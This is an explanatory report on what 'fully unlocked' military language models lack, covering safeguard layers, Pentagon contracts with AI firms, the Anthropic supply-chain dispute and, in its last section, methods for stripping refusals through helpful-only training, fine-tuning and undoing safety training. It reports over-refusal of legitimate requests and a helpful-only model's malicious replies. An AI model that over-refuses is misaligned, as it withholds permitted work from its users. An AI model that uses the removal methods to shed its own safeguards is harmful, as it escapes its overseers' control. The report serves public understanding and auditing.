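# "Fully unlocked" AI models for military customers: what is removed and how it could be audited

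## What safeguards does a deployed language model have, and what could "fully unlocked" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text, such as a question, an instruction or a document. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic sell the public access to such models, and in 2025 all four agreed to develop military prototypes for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since that year). Some of the versions that soldiers and intelligence analysts use decline fewer requests or have fewer filters than the public versions. "Fully unlocked" loosely describes such a model, but the phrase has no agreed technical meaning, so readers cannot tell from it what the supplier removed.

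A safeguard is anything that limits what a deployed model will do or what people may use it for. Some safeguards are trained into the model. Others are separate programs, contract terms, or people who review records. A customer's safeguard configuration is the full list of safeguards active for that customer, with their versions and settings.

### How training produces a refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the run and repeats. The probabilities depend on the weights, billions of numbers that start out random and change during training. The developer feeds in a very large amount of text and, at each position, computes the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5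 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An optimisation procedure then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The result can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with three more, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore add a second phase of training. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write example requests with good replies, and developers train the model further on those. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces replies, people mark the ones they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Scale AI, an American data company, used both methods for Defense Llama, a military model. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Scale AI's team fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon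 policy, then adjusted its tone with examples based on the intelligence community's style guides.

Safety training uses the same method with different examples. Developers collect hazardous requests, pair them with replies that decline, and train the model until it is likely to decline such requests. The model therefore generates a refusal the same way as any other reply, and its weights contain no list of banned topics that an engineer could edit. The model also learns to decline requests that merely resemble the examples, so it can refuse a question about recognising a landmine as well as one about building a landmine. A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones. Developers make such models for their own tests. Anthropic, for example, ran some of its risk evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 on helpful-only snapshots.

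The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a typical refusal. Asked to help rank targets for drone strikes, the consumer version of ChatGPT replied, "I can't provide a prioritization scheme for conducting UAV airstrikes". Many failures to answer are less explicit. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines on grounds of safety or policy, and as a deflection if the reply changes the subject or is too general to be useful. The paper separately counts cases where the model lacks the knowledge to answer and cases where it returns nothing.

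In their main test, FitzGerald and his co-authors gave 31 public models 221 realistic questions that US Army veterans had written expecting refusals. The share answered ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and gains if the public ones look unusable. Newer models have also overtaken most of those tested. And the questions were deliberately hard cases, whereas most military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, as Fortune (2026) noted. Such refusals should be rare in that work.

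### From request to reply

When a soldier types a question into a chat window, the model has already received instructions that the soldier cannot see, usually called the system prompt. They describe who the users are, which subjects call for caution and what tone to take. The supplier writes the system prompt for its own app, but a customer that builds on the supplier's programming interface typically writes its own. Suppliers train their models to put the supplier's rules ahead of the customer's where they conflict. Anyone with permission to edit the system prompt can change it in minutes, so it is the safeguard a customer is most likely to be able to change alone. Editing it is also a weak way to change the model's behavior, because the instructions are only more input. A model with heavy safety training may keep refusing to answer questions about explosives even when the system prompt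 describes its users as mine-clearance teams.

A runtime filter may check the question before it reaches the model. The filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that scores the text for some hazard (say, from 0 to 1 for weapons content). If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter can block the request, return a blank, or pass the request to another model. For instance, when Anthropic restored public access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it added filtering that diverts some cybersecurity questions to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

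Whoever runs the servers controls the filter. If the filter runs in the supplier's data centre, the customer cannot change it, but the supplier can move its threshold in minutes or train a new filter over a longer period, without altering the main model. FitzGerald and colleagues separated blank replies from refusals because they presumed that runtime filters had caused the blanks, and that a supplier could lift those filters far more readily than it could change the model's own behaviour. The threshold matters as much as the filter's presence, because at a setting of 1.0 the program in this example would still run and appear in an inventory of safeguards but would never block anything.

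If the question gets through, the next safeguard is the model's trained behaviour. The supplier controls this for as long as it alone holds the weights. Changing it means training or editing a new version and then testing that version, which is likely to take weeks or more for a large commercial model. Customers of a cloud service cannot do this, but a customer with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, can do it alone, and a small adjustment may take only hours. Ordinary settings also affect whether a model answers. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, answered 58.1% of the veterans' questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 16.6% with it on, so an inventory would need to record a model's settings as well as its name.

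A second runtime filter may check the outgoing reply and cut it short. This helps when an innocent-looking request leads to hazardous text. Control and speed are similar to those of the request filter, and the two filters can have different thresholds.

Logging stores requests and replies. Account monitoring searches those records for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as one user splitting a prohibited task across forty conversations. Someone can then suspend the account or tighten a filter, but only after the first reply has gone out. Whoever holds the records controls this safeguard and can change what the system keeps with a few settings. ChatGPT Mil, the version that OpenAI supplies for sensitive but unclassified Pentagon work, keeps data inside its own environment, according to Fortune, and OpenAI does not train on it. Neither fact establishes whether anyone at OpenAI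 can read the logs. A military customer can add its own monitoring, but it can switch off the supplier's only if it runs the system.

The usage policy is the supplier's written rules on what customers may do with the model. It binds people, often through a contract, and doesn't change the model's replies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out terms under which the Pentagon may use the company's models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes", followed by limits concerning autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The parties reached that agreement on 27 February 2026 and had added more language on surveillance by 2 March. Rewording a contract can evidently be quicker than retraining a model, though both parties must agree to the changes. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would depend on logs, filters or its own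 staff on site to detect a breach.

Where the model runs largely determines who can change the rest of the system. In the supplier's cloud, the supplier keeps the weights and the filters. An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet or to the supplier, so updates come in and records go out only when someone carries them. An edge device is hardware in the field, such as a drone or a laptop, that runs the model without a data centre. The customer then holds the weights, and an enemy might eventually obtain them. Moving between these arrangements is slow because it requires new hardware, security approval and usually a new contract. A customer can make the move alone only if it already has the weights and the right to install them elsewhere.

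OpenAI confines its classified deployment to the cloud, runs and updates the filters itself, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because those would need edge deployment. According to *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an essay from inside the company, no such set of controls can be perfect. EdgeRunner AI has taken the opposite approach with the US Army. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* describes its EdgeRunner-Camo as an open-weight model for air-gapped use that does not depend on an outside company's cloud. With access to the weights, the Army would have the technical means to change or delete any safeguard in the model itself.

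### Four meanings of one phrase

No public contract, technical standard or research paper appears to define "fully unlocked", and it is hard to find an official or supplier who applies the phrase to a military model. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, promised in a speech to have the military's stores of data "unlocked", according to Air University, the US Air Force's education arm, but he was not talking about models. Press coverage of models uses similar terms. The Decoder wrote of "unrestricted" models, and The Jerusalem Post, drawing on Reuters, of tools "without many of the standard restrictions". TechRadar announced access to "ChatGPT's full power". A Pentagon contract document called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", but both parties deny that the final agreement contains this wording.

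Officials also blur the layers. In a podcast covered by Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, recalled worrying about relying on Anthropic in combat: "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". These are three different problems, and fixing one would not fix the other two. An outage is a hosting and access problem, a guardrail that "picked up" sounds like a runtime filter, and a refusal usually comes from training.

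At least four separate conditions could earn a model the label, and each can hold while the other three do not.

The weights may lack safety training, but the model can still have other safeguards. For example, a developer testing a helpful-only model in-house can keep it behind strict filters and log every word. OpenAI distinguishes a lack of safety training from the next condition when it says that it gives the Pentagon neither "guardrails off" models nor models without safety training.

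The supplier may have switched the filters off. The effect of this depends on what the filters were blocking. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6% of the veterans' questions and returned a blank for another 12.8%. Even if filters caused every blank, and removing them turned every blank into a full answer, the model would have answered only 59.4%. Nearly all the remaining responses were refusals and deflections by the model itself.

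"Fully unlocked" could mean that the contract sets no limits on use. Two legal commentaries on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in Lawfare and Reason (2026), distinguish a demand for Claude without contractual restrictions from a demand that Anthropic retrain it. The first would leave the model unchanged, so it could still refuse requests that the contract allows. TechRadar missed this distinction. It reported that OpenAI builds safeguards into the Pentagon's ChatGPT at the model level, but in the same sentence inferred from the words "all lawful uses" that the product should not be technically restricted.

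Finally, the supplier may be unable to see how people use the model. This can make little difference to what the model refuses. EdgeRunner AI built EdgeRunner 20B for military work from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and ran it on its own serving set-up, without OpenAI's servers or filters. EdgeRunner 20B still refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, almost exactly the same rate as gpt-oss-20b, because the effects of safety training remained in the weights. Methods for removing those effects exist, but they have drawbacks.

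Most real products fall between locked and unlocked. Anthropic said that its Claude Gov models, built for US national security agencies, refuse less when handling classified material and went through the same safety testing as its other models. That describes a change on one subject and leaves out filters and monitoring. OpenAI claims that other laboratories have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and rely on usage policies instead. This would be the opposite of a heavily filtered model supplied under an unrestricted contract. OpenAI competes with these laboratories and offers no evidence for its claim.

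Much of the confusion comes from people using "guardrail" to mean different things. Anthropic has used it for the oversight that fully autonomous weapons would need, which goes well beyond anything inside a language model. Michael told DefenseScoop "We want guardrails", but insisted that suppliers would not set the rules for how the technology operates. On that view, the Pentagon could replace all of a supplier's safeguards with its own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards on the model. She may be right about the intention, but the phrase itself refers only to refusals, and a model that seldom refuses can still run behind filters and under close monitoring. It can also fail to help without refusing. MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, deflected 21.3% of the veterans'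 questions, and a count of refusals alone would leave those out.

### One question in three configurations

Take an invented supplier with three versions of one model. The "unlocked" version here meets all four conditions, which is the extreme case.

| Safeguard | Public product | Government version | Unlocked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full safety training | Retrained to decline less on military subjects | Helpful-only |
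| Standing instructions | Supplier's: general public, caution on weapons | Customer's: users are military personnel | Customer's: nothing on safety |
| Filter on requests | Blocks above 0.50 | Blocks above 0.90 | None |
| Filter on replies | Blocks above 0.50 | Blocks above 0.90 | None |
| Logging and monitoring | Supplier | Customer; cleared supplier staff see flagged cases | Customer, if it chooses |
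| Usage terms | Public usage policy | Lawful purposes, with named exclusions | No limits beyond the law |
| Hosting | Supplier's cloud | Government cloud that the supplier operates | Laptop on an air-gapped network |
| Answers to 100 wordings of the mine question | 38 | 93 | 99 |

The question is how to recognise a PMN-2, a Soviet-designed anti-personnel mine. Mine-awareness lessons teach that it has a round plastic body about twelve centimetres across, with an X-shaped pressure plate on top. They also teach people who find one not to touch it, to go back the way they came, and to report it.

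A hundred people send this request to the public product, each in their own words. The request filter stops 20 of them because words like "mine" and "pressure plate" push the score above 0.50. The model refuses or deflects 40 of the 80 requests that get through and answers the other 40. The reply filter cuts off 2 of those answers, so 38 people learn what a PMN-2 looks like.

The supplier could change one safeguard at a time. If it turns off both filters but keeps the same weights, the model answers about 50 requests, assuming it answers the 20 blocked wordings at the same rate as the others. The true figure would probably be lower, because wording that trips a filter tends to trip the safety training too. If the supplier uses helpful-only weights and leaves the filters on, 80 requests reach the model, it answers them all, and the second filter removes 4 answers, leaving 76. The number stays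 at 38 if the supplier only removes every limit from the contract or only stops keeping logs.

In the government version, the filter blocks 2 wordings of the question and the model declines 5 more. The laptop version fails once, when the model misreads a clumsy sentence. The two versions' answers could be identical, so a soldier asking this question could not tell which version had produced the answer. But if someone asked for help making a nerve agent, the government version's filter should block the request and alert someone, whereas the laptop version would attempt a reply and the supplier would never know.

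Nothing in the table affects whether the model describes the mine correctly. A model that confuses the PMN-2 with another mine will do so in all three versions. The soldier with the laptop meets the fewest refusals and so will also receive the largest number of wrong answers.

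## What have military customers asked for, and what have AI companies agreed to?

No public record of a real military deal is as complete as the invented table above. The available sources are redacted contracts, company statements, press reports and court records from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The court records are the most reliable because each side had a chance to contest the facts in them, but they describe only one supplier in detail.

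### From Defense Llama to Claude Gov

In November 2024, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, which it built on Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3 is an open-weight model, meaning Meta had published its weights, so Scale AI could retrain it without Meta's help. The Pentagon cannot do this with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, because their weights are secret. It has to ask the suppliers to change them, so most of the later record is about negotiations.

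US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access to Claude Gov, models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. When Anthropic announced these models that June, it said that they refuse less when handling classified material. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described their safeguards much more fully, among the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

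According to the order, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, programs that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the second layer is very limited. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but it cannot block anything or change a reply, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition.

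Claude Gov therefore came close to meeting two of the four conditions under which a model could be called "fully unlocked". Anthropic's filters blocked nothing, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model. But the Pentagon later criticized the model as too restricted because of two sentences in a contract.

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against the company, but Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, found nothing in the record to indicate that the agency thought the limits malicious or even negligent. The episode is decent evidence that safeguards configured for the public can obstruct legitimate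 official work, though poor evidence of sabotage.

### The four contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept later sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of documents about the agreements. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the unredacted parts.

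Under the agreements, which went well beyond software sales, the Pentagon could give the four companies test datasets and briefings on its operations and on threats, so that they could adapt their products to military problems. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models performed, run simulated scenarios with them and forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it forecasts the dangers of its own products.

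All four contracts envisaged "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so the Pentagon was evidently paying for models that would be adapted to its needs. But "refinement" could mean better knowledge of logistics or fewer refusals about explosives, and the readable passages don't specify which. Later amendments added more items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

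### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause that would let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Reuters reported the following month that the Pentagon wanted companies to supply their tools without many of the standard restrictions.

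Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, between December and March. He argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The weapons argument should weaken as models become more reliable, but the surveillance argument should get stronger because a more capable model can combine more records about more people.

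The two limits were also narrower than they appeared in the public argument, because neither prohibited Claude from helping people choose targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", even after Hegseth had ordered the military to phase them out.

The Pentagon's main objection was about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael made a more practical objection in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious problem, because an officer in the middle of an operation might have to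 wait for a private company to decide. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's competence. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

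At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that these threats conflict, since the designation implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and invoking the Act implies that it is essential to it.

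Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". The surrounding text concerns Anthropic's terms of service and does not mention training or filters, so this was not clearly a demand for an unlocked model.

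Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Where the two court cases stand

The first law that Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress wrote that law in 2010 with attacks on military networks in mind. The Pentagon also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March 2026, and it has won one case and so far lost the other.

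In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the 2010 law allows. She ruled against Anthropic on its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Lin noted that both sides agreed it could choose another supplier.

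The government's technical case changed during the litigation. In his memorandum of 2 March, which gave the reasons for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March. Anthropic responded with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. By 24 March Michael had shifted to the concern that Anthropic might supply a subverted model as an update. An update to Claude replaces the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before they approve it. The government did not explain in the record why that testing would miss a subverted model. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on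 the claim that they could not trust Anthropic.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took that worry more seriously. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. On 25 September the two judges upheld the designation over Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In the opinion's central reasoning, quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic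 might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks.

The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work, despite the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

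The fear that persuaded the majority applies to any supplier that alone controls a model's training. The Pentagon cannot tell what a model will refuse to do by reading its weights, and a contract does not change that. Government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude's behaviour regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. By that reasoning, the government could still have suspected Anthropic even if the company had signed the "all lawful uses" clause. Outsiders trying to find out which safeguards a military model still has face much the same problem as the Pentagon does in checking that none are hidden.

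### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and making high-stakes automated decisions, such as those of a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

The part of the contract that OpenAI published is more conditional than the list. It prohibits the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it prohibits nothing where none of them does. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already require human approval under the same authorities. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could in principle loosen the restriction by rewriting the policy. OpenAI denies this,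 saying the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not affect it. In the published extract, however, the only one cited with the date of a particular version is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Other clauses may specify the versions of the rest, but OpenAI has not published the full contract.

The wording on surveillance grew stronger within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, again as consistent with existing authorities. The text added by 2 March forbids the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before they could use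 its services.

OpenAI also promised safeguards in the software. It ruled out "guardrails off" models and said that it kept full discretion over its filters and other technical protections, and that it was unwilling to remove key ones to make its models perform better on national security work. The contract documents support only part of this account. The Intercept found that a version dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. The government completely redacted a section of that version headed "System Oversight", which may well contain the discretion OpenAI describes.

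The California case also bears on OpenAI's claim that other laboratories had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The claim is at least partly true of Anthropic. Claude Gov had no filter that could block a request, and only a contract backed its two remaining limits. But the claim leaves out Claude's training, and the court record does not cover Google or xAI. Amodei criticized OpenAI in turn, calling the safety layer in its Pentagon deal "safety theater" in a staff memo published by The Information. The two companies compete for the same customer, and neither has published enough about its military models to allow a comparison. OpenAI did tell the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

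### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Most of these arguments concern what the Pentagon may do with a model. But The Intercept counts two released files that show the Pentagon asking OpenAI for a model that refuses less. The outlet has described only one of them in detail, a version of OpenAI's contract labelled "P00003" that expands the July 2025 deal.

The phrase appears in a list of things OpenAI would have to deliver. One item is to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" on national security problems. The document defines the models as ones that OpenAI builds for national security work and that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not describe the problems or the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing.

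OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they agreed to this. An OpenAI spokesman said the document looked like an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the language after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the files it received were marked as drafts. A separate form, signed by both parties on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version numbered P00003.

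A Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. A few hours later, after The Intercept had approached OpenAI for comment, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and that the file may have been a draft. He promised a full explanation and then stopped answering. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the right one would follow, but gave no definite date.

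The Pentagon fairly clearly asked for the clause, since OpenAI's own denial attributes the wording to the department. It is less clear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. The signed form and the lawyer's first answer suggest that it did, but there are also two denials and a retraction, and the form might refer to a later text with the same number. OpenAI said it had "never agreed" to such language. The Pentagon's denial was narrower. It said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI", which could be true even if an earlier contract had contained it. The Intercept is not entirely neutral, because it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, but its account includes the evidence against its own interpretation. Publishing the correct version of P00003 would settle the question.

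The agreement of 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining OpenAI Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. So the parties kept some provision for these models after they supposedly signed the disputed version, and the public cannot read how the contract now defines them. Both denials concern specific wording, so neither rules out a clause to the same effect in different words.

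The phrase would be a poor specification even if both parties had signed it. A refusal rate means little without a stated set of requests to measure it against, and the parts of P00003 that outsiders can read do not name one. They also do not say how OpenAI should reach the minimum. The company could retrain the model, rewrite its system prompt or raise the threshold on a filter, and an auditor would have to look for each change in a different place.

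### Google and xAI

The public knows less about the other two suppliers, Google and xAI. Both also reached follow-up agreements to bring their models onto classified networks, and Hegseth's January memorandum implies that any contract signed after it contains the "any lawful use" language. Google's agreement reportedly has a clause under which the company adjusts its safety settings when the government asks. If the reports are right, Google lacks the full discretion that OpenAI claims, because a customer that can have the settings changed on request controls the filters in practice, even if the supplier runs them.

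The released files on Google and xAI contain no oversight section like the one in OpenAI's contract. The two companies may still have a similar arrangement. OpenAI's section is in a classified-network contract, and the government had not yet released Google's or xAI's contracts of that kind when The Intercept reported on the files. Neither company answered questions about its terms.

### How much does "lawful" rule out?

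Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records from a data broker and asks a model to map the movements of a million Americans, and that both the purchase and the analysis are legal. A contract that says only "all lawful uses" permits this. Anthropic's terms prohibited it as mass surveillance. Whether OpenAI's first text prohibited it depends on what "unconstrained" means, but the text added by 2 March does prohibit it, because the office is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. If the office were tracking foreign suspects and accidentally collected the same Americans' records, the word "intentionally" would probably put the work outside OpenAI's prohibition. Amodei had warned of this kind of accident, saying that Claude might collect more than its user meant it to.

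The Pentagon's best argument is that the government, rather than vendors, should set such limits. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and the public can vote out politicians who get it wrong but not a software vendor. Vendors' limits can also be vague. An officer whose contract rules out "mass surveillance" has to guess how many people must be watched before the term applies, and four suppliers could each give a different answer about the same task. Some critics of the military share part of this view. Khlaaf worries that corporations get to make determinations in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

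The reply is that "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. Part of the relevant law is the Pentagon's own policy, and because the uses are classified, the people affected may never learn enough to bring a case. A use can also be lawful when the model isn't good enough for the task. For example, an officer may lawfully ask for a list of targets and receive one that includes a school. Anthropic's position on weapons rested mainly on whether the model is good enough, which a company that has tested its own model can judge better than a court can. But that doesn't clearly justify a permanent veto for the company, since it could give the Pentagon its test results and let the department answer for the decision.

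## How can refusals be reduced in the model itself, and what does that cost?

There are four main ways to reduce refusals by changing the model itself rather than its filters or system prompt. A developer can leave out safety training, retrain a finished model on examples that answer requests instead of refusing them, edit out the internal signal linked to refusing, or train a military model from the start without refusal data. All four should lower the refusal rate, but they differ in who can use them and what else they change.

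### Leaving out safety training

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The company removed safety-related requests and refusals from the examples used in the second phase of training. It then trained the model against a reward model, a program that scores replies, to make it answer every request. Besides getting no practice in refusing, a helpful-only model has therefore been trained to answer whatever people ask.

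Only the supplier can do this with a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude, because the work starts from the weights from before safety training. Some developers of open-weight models also publish that earlier version, so a customer with enough staff and computing power could run the second phase itself.

A helpful-only model keeps both the knowledge and the gaps from its first phase of training. If the developer screened weapons manuals out of the training text, the model will attempt a question about fuzes and may well get it wrong. A buyer also can't assume that a model labeled "helpful-only" will never refuse. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI's helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, still declined requests in some domains.

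Leaving out safety training also removes behaviour that any armed force would want to keep. Wang and his co-authors put 44 questions to the helpful-only GPT-4o, and 7% of its replies showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. These replies fell in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. If a chat tool is open to a whole army, some of its users will be in crisis.

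### Retraining a finished model

A supplier can also change which requests a finished model refuses. OpenAI did this for computer security in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes a fine-tuned variant of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse compiled software for flaws. OpenAI called it "cyber-permissive" and offered it to professionals whose identity it had checked.

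A developer can reduce refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, using examples that pair requests the model used to decline with competent answers. Adding examples of requests the model should still refuse can limit the change to one subject. This makes retraining the most selective way to alter a finished model, but also the one that depends most on the examples, which outsiders rarely see.

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, and customers can sometimes do so without them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers cheaply undid the safety training of open-weight models. In one case, researchers did the same to a closed model through the supplier's fine-tuning service. A supplier can close such a service or screen what customers send to it, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

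Refusals can also weaken when nobody intends it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, retrained eight open-weight chat models on harmless data. In 84 of the 138 resulting versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. General instruction-following examples weakened refusals in 54 of 63 lighter retraining runs on the seven main models, while maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. An army that adapts a model to its own paperwork might therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident. Refusals might also stay the same, as they did when EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b for military work.

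Cao and his co-authors asked whether the retrained models had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to each original model and applied them unchanged to the retrained versions. Probes reading the numbers at the end of the user's request ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.87% of the time in every version. This held even for a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3%.

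The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the last point before the reply begins. There, the probe typically kept only 38% of its original separation between the two groups in the versions whose refusals had weakened, against 87% in the versions that still refused. So the models still detected that a request was harmful, but less of that information reached the point where the reply starts. A probe shows only that information is present, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the model uses it. Still, the result suggests that this kind of retraining weakens the link between detecting harm and refusing, while leaving the detection in place.

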